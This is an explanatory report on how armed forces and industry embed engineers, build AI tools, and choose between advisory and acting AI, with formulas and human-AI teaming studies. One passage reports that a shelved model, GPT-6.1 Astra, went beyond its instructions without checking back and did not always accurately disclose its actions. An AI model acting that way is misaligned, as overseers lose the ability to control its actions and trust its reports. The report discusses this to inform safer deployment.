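| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may change the software | Who maintains it when the engineers leave | How dependence on a supplier arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18th Airborne Corps and Maven | The Pentagon, through research contracts and later licences; some companies absorbed costs | The companies, towards goals set by the corps | The companies, for as long as the Pentagon pays | One company's platform comes to hold the unit's daily routine |
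| Forward-deployed engineers from a supplier | The customer, through the contract | Mainly the supplier | The customer, if it has the skills; otherwise the supplier, for a fee | The supplier's engineers help to shape the requirements |
| Sweeney's proposed Air Force career field | The Air Force, in salaries | Air Force engineers, within the limits of the platform | The next engineer posted to the unit | The tools run on commercial platforms |
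| Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit | The Air Force | The unit's own programmers and its contractors | The unit, which is permanent | The unit needs a commercial platform and hired programmers |
| Navy submarine sonar | The Navy | A Navy office that chooses among developers | The Navy and its main contractor, at the next regular upgrade | One contractor fits all the parts together |
| Tools built by soldiers | Nobody separately: the soldier has a salary and the Army has a licence | The soldier who built the tool | Often nobody in particular | The tool works only on the platform where the soldier built it |

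### Engineers who work for the supplier

Palantir began placing its own staff with customers in about 2006 and called them *forward-deployed engineers*, after soldiers posted close to the action. *Forward-Deployed Engineering and AI in Defence Operations*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, explains that the company sent them in pairs: a "Delta", who wrote the software, and an "Echo", often a former officer, who understood how the customer's organisation really worked. The Echo could see what the task was but needed the Delta to build anything, and a Delta working alone could write excellent software for the wrong task. In the refuelling problem, the Echo would ask which pair of aircraft was carrying the missiles.

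Unlike ordinary consultants, these engineers stay on the supplier's payroll. When they solve a problem for one unit, the supplier can add the solution to its standard product for all customers. Later customers benefit, and so does the supplier, which has learned from the first customer's operators at that customer's expense.

IDSA recommends the model to India's armed forces but sees two dangers. The unit may have nobody who can maintain what the engineers leave behind, and engineers who spend months learning a unit's needs can end up defining those needs in terms of their own product. IDSA therefore wants embedding to have a time limit and clear milestones, and wants armed forces eventually to train such engineers themselves. It also argues that the engineers have no reason to prolong the work, which seems optimistic, since an engineer may want to finish the job while the employer wants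 to renew the contract. Some of the article's account of the model comes from business blogs enthusiastic about it.

Maven shows how hard it can be to tell who owns what. Terrill describes the platform as government property that Palantir developed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in a demonstration reported by DefenseScoop. Both may be partly right, because according to CSIS one Pentagon office paid for the licences while a government intelligence agency produced the algorithms that recognise objects. Stanley prefers licensing the software. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), he says a licence means the Pentagon doesn't have to worry about development, and the software can keep improving while the licence runs. But a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the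 military's main command platform would lock Palantir in for a decade.

The Pentagon has already discovered one such dependence. Maven's language features ran on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk, which meant military suppliers had to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic went to court. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, admitted the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to another on classified networks. Operators can therefore lose a feature they rely on because of a dispute they have no part in, even if they work well with their engineers.

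### Engineers who work for the armed forces

Sweeney's brief, which supplied the refuelling problem, proposes a new Air Force career field for AI engineers, who would be members of the service. It follows an imaginary engineer through a first posting to a fighter squadron. The engineer begins by automating the paperwork of moving to a new base, then the squadron's schedules and briefing documents, then fuel planning. Advice to crews in the air comes later. This order is sensible because the engineer learns the squadron's work on tasks where a mistake only wastes time, and the operators learn whether to trust the engineer.

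Sweeney also wants engineers to "red-team" the operators, which means looking for ways they might misuse a tool or be misled by it. New tools should start where errors do little harm. A fuel planner, for example, should not be tried first on a flight across an ocean.

No squadron has tried the complete scheme, and its weak point is probably retention. The Air Force was short of 1,848 pilots in August 2024, by Sweeney's account, and engineers, unlike pilots, can take their skills to a software company. Promotion is another problem, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Army officers usually need at least three top ratings to become majors, and a senior officer may give them to no more than half of the people they rate. The Army sends graduates of its AI scholarship to a single unit, where they compete with one another. If their ratings were assigned at random,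 only one in eight would get three top ratings in a row. Sweeney's plan to spread engineers across many units would avoid this competition, but a lone engineer might have a boss who can't tell good code from bad.

Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, grew out of a 2016 visit by members of a Pentagon advisory board to the American air operations centre in Qatar. They found airmen planning each day's refuelling on a whiteboard, with the help of spreadsheets. Air Force staff and programmers from the company Pivotal worked with the planners and replaced the whiteboard with planning software within a few months. The first version did not use AI. Officials said the fuel it saved soon covered its cost. The saving is an estimate because the number of flights also changed from month to month, though fuel is still easier to measure than the efficiency of a targeting cell.

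In 2017 the Air Force cancelled a Northrop Grumman contract to modernise its air operations centres because the work was years late and its cost had roughly doubled. Supporters of Kessel Run often contrast its work with that contract, a little unfairly. Kessel Run had replaced one whiteboard, which is much easier than replacing a whole centre's software, and it took far longer when it attempted the rest. Its more lasting advantage is that airmen learned to program alongside Pivotal's staff and the unit stayed in existence, so planners could still contact someone for help.

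### Regular upgrades to submarine sonar

The US Navy has kept engineers and operators working closely together for longer than any other organisation described here. In the 1990s it found that its submarines were losing their advantage in hearing Russian ones, and that its purpose-built sonar computers were slow and expensive to replace. It moved sonar processing to commercial computers, which let engineers update the hardware and software separately, each about every two years.

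Companies, universities and Navy laboratories propose new algorithms for an upgrade, and expert groups compare them on recordings from real submarines. Sonar operators from the fleet then try the promising ones ashore, before a submarine takes the new version to sea. Because the groups test every algorithm on the same recordings, engineers can tell fairly well which one detects more. This is closer to a controlled test than anything in the published history of Maven. The operators' part matters because recordings can't show how a tired crew will use the new display.

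Speed has a drawback here too, because a two-year cycle leaves little time for a long trial and a 90-day cycle leaves even less. The Pentagon's test office has repeatedly warned that submarines deploy with new versions before the Navy has finished testing them in realistic conditions.

### Soldiers who build their own tools

An operator who can program, or has software that makes programming unnecessary, can build a tool without explaining the work to an engineer. Warrant Officer Charles Davis looks after maintenance for an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division, which must be able to deploy within 18 hours. He used Maven to build tools that combine the battalion's records of people and equipment to show commanders how ready it is. "No one told me I couldn't," he said in DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*. His brigade has also begun to use the tools.

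VECTOR had a rougher start. A non-commissioned officer built it on Vantage, another Palantir platform that the Army uses, to help soldiers write performance evaluations and prepare for promotion boards. A message that circulated in early 2026 claimed that VECTOR drew on the records of past boards. DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR* reports that within days the Army suspended the tool for a "compliance review" and denied that it had access to sensitive historical data. The two accounts conflict, so either soldiers were about to take career advice from a tool without the data described in the message, or one soldier had connected private records to an unapproved program. The Army's chief information officer later told DefenseScoop that VECTOR had been offline only briefly and that such reviews were standard.

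When one person is both operator and engineer, there is nobody else to ask the awkward questions. The builder may also move on. If Davis is posted to another base, his battalion may have nobody who understands the tools it relies on. A team at I Corps has tried to avoid this. It is developing artillery software with an outside company, Leidos, according to the U.S. Army's *Striving to maximize efficiency and streamline the future*. AFCEA reports that the team has asked a permanent Army school to include the tool in its training, so an institution would still teach it after its makers have left.

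### Which practices recur, and how good is the evidence?

The evidence is strongest for short cycles that end in real use. The 18th Airborne, Kessel Run and the submarine force all worked this way on very different problems, and the Navy has done so for more than two decades. The Navy's comparisons using recorded sounds give good reason to think that its algorithms improved. They don't show that a two-year cycle is better than a one-year or four-year cycle, and the test office's warnings suggest that a cycle can be too short.

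Placing engineers in the operators' workplace is the practice that participants praise most. It was part of the Maven and Kessel Run projects, and developers and operators also shared a floor in the Air Force's recent trials of advisory AI. It helps because somebody nearby can act when people notice a fault or a need, as happened with the weather repair and the whiteboard. But no one has compared similar units with and without embedded engineers. The evidence justifies trying the practice but does not show how many engineers a unit needs or for how long.

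The evidence for setting goals instead of fixed requirements comes largely from Maven, which also had generous research money, enthusiastic generals and companies willing to lose money. GAO's examples of programmes that fixed their plans too early also support setting goals. The evidence for competition between suppliers is somewhat stronger, because both Maven and the sonar programme could compare rival algorithms and drop the worse one. But competition weakens over time if every algorithm has to run on one company's platform.

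On leadership, Sweeney looks beyond Maven to a historian's study of four major military innovations, whose leaders all stayed unusually long. The brief recommends that the Air Force's head of AI serve six to ten years. However, the historian chose the four cases because they succeeded, and a long tenure can also keep a stubborn leader with a bad idea in place.

Most evidence about maintenance comes from problems that arise without it. A unit that can't name the person who will repair a tool next year is taking an obvious risk, but nobody seems to have counted how many tools fail because no one is assigned to repair them.

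Almost all of these cases were published because somebody saw them as successes. An embedded engineer who achieved nothing in six months with a squadron is unlikely to feature in a policy brief. The armed services could correct for this bias at little cost. They will not have enough engineers for every unit that wants one, so they could choose the first units at random and compare them with those still waiting. They could measure how many faults operators report, how quickly those faults are fixed, and whether people still use the software a year later.

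## Why start with an AI that advises?

Engineers who sit beside operators for months will still miss something, and the first version of their system will make mistakes that nobody expected. The organisation has to decide what the AI may do until those mistakes are found. Many people in defence, medicine and industry recommend that the AI only advise at first and act later, and some regulators have built this order into staged schemes. Even Ford (2026), who works for the industrial supplier Honeywell and argues in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that plants should give AI more power, thinks they should do it in steps.

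### Five reasons for advice first

The most obvious reason is that a person can stop a mistake before it does any harm. When the refuelling program proposes sending away pair A, a battle manager who knows about pair A's missiles can send pair B instead, and the team loses only a few seconds. This works because the battle manager knows something that isn't in the program. An analyst who has to approve the label on a blurred image, with only that same image to go on, will catch far fewer mistakes.

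Engineers learn from the disagreement too. If the battle manager picks pair B and notes why, the engineers find out that the program should take weapons into account. If the program had acted alone, pair A would have left, and probably nobody would have noticed the mistake if no attack came that day. A log of rejected advice therefore includes mistakes that would have had no visible consequences. The log doesn't show who was right, so somebody has to go through the rejections with the operators, which is easier if the engineers work nearby. Accepted advice is less informative, because the log entry is the same whether the operator thought carefully or agreed without reading the advice.

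Meanwhile, operators learn where the system fails. Ford describes a Honeywell assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery that predicted possible alarms up to 10 minutes ahead, and argues that such uses let operators see whether the AI picks out conditions that matter. This is plausible, but an operator who acts on a prediction and then hears no alarm can't know whether it would have sounded without the intervention. Ford also doesn't say how many predictions were false. Operators probably learn more from advice they can check independently, such as a fuel figure, than from warnings of events they are supposed to prevent. Whenever the engineers change the software, operators have to relearn some of where it fails.

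An AI that only advises does not change who is responsible or who has legal authority. A nurse who is already allowed to call a doctor needs no new permission to do so when a program suggests it. An AI that acts raises harder questions, such as who authorised the action and who answers for it. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. An advisory system can go into service before the new rules and training are ready. However, operators who get more advice than they can check are still formally responsible for decisions they are hardly making.

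Finally, an organisation can easily stop using an advisory AI. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off an algorithm when it became less accurate, and carried on without it. They could do this because people were still doing the work. If a hospital lets an AI adjust treatment and then cuts the night shift, switching the AI off means hiring nurses. An advisory AI can also become hard to remove if managers cut staff because of it or operators forget how to work without it, but this usually takes longer.

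### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking advice takes time, and a simple sum shows how much time it is worth. Suppose an AI recommends adjustments to a chemical process, and measure every cost in minutes of lost production. Let *e* be the share of its recommendations that are wrong and *C* the cost of a wrong action. If the AI acts alone, its mistakes cost on average

*e* × *C* per decision.

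If it only advises, a wrong recommendation does harm only when the plant controller accepts it. Let *w* be the share of wrong recommendations that the controller accepts, and *D* the cost of review and delay, which applies to every recommendation, right or wrong. The average cost is then

*e* × *w* × *C* + *D* per decision.

Advice does less harm overall when *D* is less than *e* × (1 − *w*) × *C*, the average harm that the controller prevents. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and a wrong action loses 100 minutes, an AI that acts alone loses an average of 5 minutes per decision. A controller who accepts 40% of the wrong recommendations reduces this to 2 minutes, so the check is worthwhile if it loses less than 3 minutes. If the controller accepts 90% of them, the check must lose less than half a minute.

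| Share of recommendations that are wrong (*e*) | Cost of a wrong action (*C*) | Share of wrong recommendations accepted (*w*) | Check is worthwhile if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40% | 3 |
| 5% | 100 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 40% | 30 |

If the AI becomes ten times more reliable, the check is worth a tenth as much, so it makes sense to drop some checks as a system improves. But if a wrong action could start a fire that stops production for 10,000 minutes, about a week, checking each recommendation is worth up to half an hour even with the better AI.

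*w* depends on the operator, the task, how the system presents its advice, and *D*. A controller who hurries spends less time on each check but will probably accept more bad advice, so it would be a mistake to combine a careful reviewer's *w* with a hasty reviewer's *D*.

The calculation makes several other simplifying assumptions, including that the controller never rejects good advice. Suppose they reject 10% of it, and each rejection loses 20 minutes. Since 95% of the recommendations are right, this adds 1.9 minutes to the average decision, and the limit for a careful controller falls from 3 minutes to 1.1. For the controller who accepts 90% of the wrong recommendations, the limit falls below zero, so letting the AI act would lose less time even if checking were instant.

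The formula also assumes that a controller who rejects a wrong recommendation always does the right thing instead, and that an acting AI's mistakes can't be reversed. Both assumptions favour advice. Leaving out what engineers and operators learn has the opposite effect, and that learning could be very valuable in the first months. The formula also treats every mistake as equally harmful, although controllers may be better or worse at spotting disastrous mistakes than trivial ones. Finally, it compares advice only with an AI that acts, so an infection warning could come out ahead and still be worse for the ward than having no AI.

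### AI can act now, but unevenly

AI can now do much more than give advice. A few years ago it couldn't, and that was the simplest reason to restrict it to advice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how AI agents are speeding up research at the company, which makes ChatGPT. According to the main estimates, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 the agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

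The averages combine very different success rates. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model. These are research tasks, and an agent that fails to finish one hasn't necessarily done any damage, so the figures can't be used to estimate *e* in a control room. But they suggest that an organisation should decide task by task what an AI may do, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at another, even within one company.

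Measurement is also becoming harder. METR tests how well AI models do the kinds of work that go into AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from these tests that the models' abilities are growing fast and getting harder to measure. An organisation that can't measure *e* properly before it installs a system has a reason to start with an AI that advises, because it can count the AI's mistakes while operators are still catching some of them.

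A capable AI may also do more than anyone asked. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do more complex tasks without human help. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The Wall Street Journal reported that it did not always accurately disclose its actions.

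OpenAI had found that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than an earlier model at staying within its authorised scope. A newer model can therefore be worse at this, and an organisation that has tested one version can't assume the next will behave as well. The episode is also somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's tests found the problem before release, and it has little bearing on a narrow program that can only calculate fuel.

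An organisation that wants advice from a general-purpose model can limit the model's access so that it can read the tanker schedule but not change it. The model can still give bad advice or describe its work inaccurately, but it can't move a tanker. If it can log in and change the schedule, only an instruction to ask first makes it advisory, and GPT-6.1 Astra was weak at this kind of restraint.

### The case for letting the AI act

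Some tasks leave no time for a person to approve each action. A car's airbag must inflate within a few hundredths of a second, and an implanted defibrillator delivers its shock when the patient may already be unconscious. Warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. None of these machines needs AI, but they show that people have long accepted machines that act alone where a person would be too slow.

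Delay can also lead to deaths when approval is possible. A patient with a severe infection may get worse before a busy doctor reads the warning. Even a perfect reviewer, with a *w* of zero, can save no more than *e* × *C*, which is 5 minutes per decision in the chemical plant. If waiting for approval loses more than that, better training and clearer screens can't make the check worthwhile.

In a war, the enemy helps to set the pace. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that experts warn of enemy AI agents that are fast, reckless and subject to less oversight. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named the targeting of weapons among the uses of AI, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Some Democratic lawmakers fear that the military is ignoring safeguards in its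 hurry. Kaushal and colleagues don't expect Western countries to keep an obvious lead in AI. If both sides have equally good AI, the side that waits for approval will be slower.

That is a strong argument for tasks where a few seconds decide the outcome, such as missile defence. It is weaker for planning next week's supplies, and people can justify too much by applying it to everything a military does. A reckless AI can also hurt the side that uses it. Kaushal and colleagues expect Western forces to gain their advantage from combining human judgement with technology, which would be hard if they removed the judgement to keep up.

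The broadest objection is that advice may add work without improving anything. Ford warns that another alert or recommendation is clutter if it doesn't improve the operation. An advisory AI leaves the operator with the original task and something extra to read, whereas an AI that acts at least takes a task away. A battle manager who repeated the refuelling program's calculation to check its answer would save no work, and accepting the answer unchecked would make *w* close to 100%.

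Advice avoids this difficulty only if checking it is easier than doing the task, as it often is. A battle manager can see that pair A has the missiles, or that a limit of 45,000 kg must be a misprint, without redoing the sum. But if an operator can't check a recommendation faster than they could work out the answer themselves, the organisation should ask why it wants advice on that task.

### The Special Operations warning tool

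A tool that the US Air Force's special operations command built during the war with Iran is a good test of both sides' arguments. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the command, described it to the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2026. On the first day of the war, a small team realised that MQ-9 drones and other aircraft were in serious danger. National agencies had top-secret intelligence that could help, but people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone crew's ground station. The team used AI "bots" to reduce the information's classification from top secret to secret and deliver it within two to three seconds of detection. People no longer took part in every step and instead supervised the process "on the loop".

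An aircraft flying at 300 km/h covers 100 km in 20 minutes and about 250 metres in three seconds. Under the old process, a warning about a missile launcher could reach a crew after they had flown past it or into its range.

Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days. He gave no number and didn't explain how the command worked it out, which must be hard because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without the tool. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, notes that Iran had by then shot down two American aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10. Those losses don't show whether the tool helped, because we don't know how many aircraft would have been lost without it.

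The tool both acts and advises. It acts when it lowers a message's classification and sends it, and nobody can review each message in two or three seconds. It advises when the warning reaches the crew, who still decide whether to turn. A false warning might cause a detour, which is less serious than losing an aircraft. A message that reveals how an agency gets its intelligence would do more harm than a false warning, because nobody can make the method secret again. Conley didn't say how often either had happened.

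His comparison also doesn't show that removing approval produced the gain. The old process was slow because people did all the work, so automation might have delivered most of the benefit even if someone still approved each warning. If approval took 30 seconds, the aircraft would fly 2.5 km while the crew waited, instead of 100 km. One reviewer could manage this when warnings were rare, but if 40 arrived together, the last would wait 20 minutes, as long as under the old process. Whether approval would be fast enough therefore depends on how many warnings arrive at once, which Conley didn't report.

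At the same hearing, Lieutenant General Ferguson of the Army's special operations command was more cautious and said AI was not a replacement for human decision-making. His command mainly uses it to predict when helicopters will need maintenance, and wants to use it next to screen intelligence for analysts. Screening differs from advice because analysts don't see the reports the program filters out, so they can't disagree with how it sorted them. To keep the benefits of advice, the command would need people to look through a sample of the discarded reports.

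### Which tasks suit which approach?

The case for starting with advice is strongest where operators have minutes or longer to decide, a wrong action is expensive or can't be undone, and operators have information that the program lacks. Refuelling plans, treatment decisions on a ward and the choice of a military course of action (a plan option with its steps, forces and timing) usually meet these conditions. If operators have time but no independent information, advice protects them much less, and the organisation should work on getting them that information or testing the system more thoroughly.

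The case for letting an AI act early on is strongest when a person can't react in time, or when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, as with sorting maintenance records or drafting a rota that people will read anyway. Asking an operator to approve hundreds of small changes a day uses up attention that they need for the serious ones.

Engineers can move some tasks towards the second extreme by limiting what the AI may do. Ford reports that, in a pilot at the Ruwais plant of Borouge, a plastics manufacturer, a Honeywell agent found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal oversight. Ford gives no error rate, so the pilot shows that a plant was willing to try this but provides little evidence of how safe it was. The general method is still sound, because if an agent can move a valve by only 2%, and an independent safety system can shut the process down, a wrong action does much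 less damage than it would if the agent controlled the whole plant.

The hardest tasks are both too fast for a person to approve and impossible to undo, such as firing at an object that may be a missile or an airliner. Advice comes too late, and an AI that acts may kill the wrong people. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand where and when to switch the automatic mode on and what it may fire at. The European Defence Agency's imaginary drone operator, for example, kept the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops.

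## When does AI advice improve an operator's decisions?

The main argument for starting with advisory AI is that an operator can stop the AI's mistakes. But the operator can also overrule the AI when it is right. If that happens too often, a skilled operator with an accurate AI will do worse than the AI alone.

### How a team can lose to its own AI

Suppose an AI labels aircraft on a radar screen as friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown, and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The operator, working alone, would be right in 80% of those 900 cases and in 50% of the other 100. The operator would therefore label 720 + 50 = 770 aircraft correctly, or 77%.

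Now the operator sees the AI's advice and either accepts it or sets it aside and decides independently. Let *a* be the share of right advice that the operator accepts and *w*, as before, the share of wrong advice. The team's accuracy is

0.9 × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.8] + 0.1 × (1 − *w*) × 0.5.

An operator who accepts 95% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice scores 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.04) + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.891 + 0.035, or 92.6%. The first term covers cases where the AI is right, and the second covers cases where it is wrong.

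| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct when the AI is right (of 900) | Correct when the AI is wrong (of 100) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 891 | 35 | 92.6% |
| 95% | 80% | 891 | 10 | 90.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 846 | 35 | 88.1% |

All three operators do far better than the 77% they would score alone. But the operator who accepts 80% of wrong advice does barely better than the 90% the AI scores alone, and the operator who rejects 30% of right advice does worse than the AI, despite catching many of its mistakes.

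Rejecting wrong advice helps half the time, and rejecting right advice does harm one time in five. But the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so the team beats the AI only if the operator is more than 3.6 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. For the three operators, this ratio is 14, 4 and 2.3. If the AI were right in 98% of cases, the operator would need a ratio of nearly 20, so a better AI is harder to improve on.

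The formula assumes that operators are about as accurate when they reject the AI's advice as they are in other cases. They will be more accurate than that if they reject advice mainly when they know something the AI doesn't. An analyst who has only the same blurred image as the AI will be less accurate, and may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that when people count overlapping evidence twice in this way, even informative advice can make their decisions worse.

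### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results were converted to standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better in that experiment, people alone or the AI alone.

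The result depended on the task. When people had to decide between fixed options, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 better. The creative result rests on only 34 comparisons, too few to rule out an effect of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose. Operators mostly make decisions, so the 0.27 loss is the relevant figure for them, although drafting a course of action is closer to creating.

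Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, combining the two gained 0.46 over the person alone. When the AI was better, combining them lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the pooled studies gave people AIs that were 73% accurate on different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, more than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

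Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is a reason to question whether an AI should always recommend a complete decision. That finding is exploratory, though, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

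Even if the AI scores higher alone, an organisation shouldn't necessarily remove the operator. If the law requires a nurse to make the decision, the hospital should compare the nurse's decisions with and without advice. By that measure, advice usually helps.

### Friend or enemy?

Both kinds of error, rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice, have killed people in air defence. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because an automated aid made an error and crews were used to relying on the automatic settings.

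Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people take such advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing.

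People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

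However, changing an answer is sometimes the right decision. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so these figures show who is easily swayed, not who relies on AI too much.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring errors. They ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original experiment. They looked at the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. In only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

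The cadets were better than the civilians at resisting bad advice, but they rejected right advice about as often, in 44% of the rounds analysed compared with 45%. This may have been reasonable, since the cadets had been right in 77% of the practice rounds and nobody had told them how accurate the adviser was. The civilians had been right in only 52%, hardly better than guessing, so they had more to gain from help. The study can't show that military training made the cadets better at resisting bad advice, because they also knew more about AI and took the test three years later than the civilians.

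### Does it help to show the AI's confidence?

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to an answer. The scores are *calibrated* if they match real accuracy, so that answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. Calibrated scores help an operator tell good advice from bad only if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. An AI that is right in 66% of cases and shows "66%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the operator judge which answers to trust.

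*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested this with 110 people, who judged which of four colours had the most dots in a short animation. Alone, they were right 55% of the time. Four groups then received advice from AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. People reached 67% when the scores were uninformative and 78% when the scores separated the answers almost perfectly. A fifth group also reached 78%, with an AI that had equally good scores but was right only 55% of the time. An organisation that picks the most accurate model may therefore miss the one that would most improve its operators' decisions.

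People can also learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. In a later experiment, reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used an AI's score to judge whether its answer was right. Those with an overconfident AI went from 55% to 87% correct over 50 rounds. When higher scores meant lower accuracy, 44% failed to learn the pattern. Participants found out immediately whether they had been right, which operators rarely do.

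Outside such experiments, the evidence is weaker. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe two earlier studies in which better-calibrated scores didn't lead to better decisions. One possible reason is that the person knows things the AI doesn't. The refuelling program might be right 90% of the time overall but much less often in the most important case, when one pair of aircraft has all the long-range missiles. A score of 90% would then be too high in that case, even though it was accurate on average.

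AI advice can be worth showing even when the AI's confidence is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI got only 46 right. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 and had no clear effect on the rest.

### When do explanations help?

An explanation can help an operator check advice, but it can also make bad advice more persuasive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarises experiments that found both effects. Contrastive explanations, which set one answer against another, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Written explanations helped non-experts detect disinformation, but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

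Explanations seem to help more when people can check them against the facts. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. A battle manager can check "the tanker is now 20 minutes away, so the limit is 4,500 kg", but "this plan best balances all the factors" gives them little to check.

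People also need to find out whether the advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review. When people saw explanations but were never told the correct answers, people and AI together performed 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and correct answers, the combination performed 0.30 better, though this estimate rests on only 24 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. The studies also differed in other ways, so the feedback may not have caused the whole difference.

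### Deciding first, and the timing of advice

Operators who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice have to think about the case and can notice when the advice differs from their own answer, but they may also be reluctant to change their minds. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides data on both effects from seven studies in which clinicians diagnosed each case, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision.

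In three of the seven studies, the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. Working alone, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI in those three studies and less accurate in the other four. Campagner and colleagues prove that, if people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, a team can beat a more accurate AI only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate, the clinicians' overrides were not right more often than wrong.

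In the four studies for which Campagner and colleagues give counts, clinicians usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, even if the AI was right. They resisted wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time and took right advice that contradicted them only 16% to 41% of the time. In the study of knee scans, for example, radiologists who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice in 202 of 223 cases (91%), but those who had been wrong switched to the AI's right answer in only 46 of 284 cases (16%). Campagner and colleagues blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but these counts suggest that clinicians more often failed to accept the AI's corrections.

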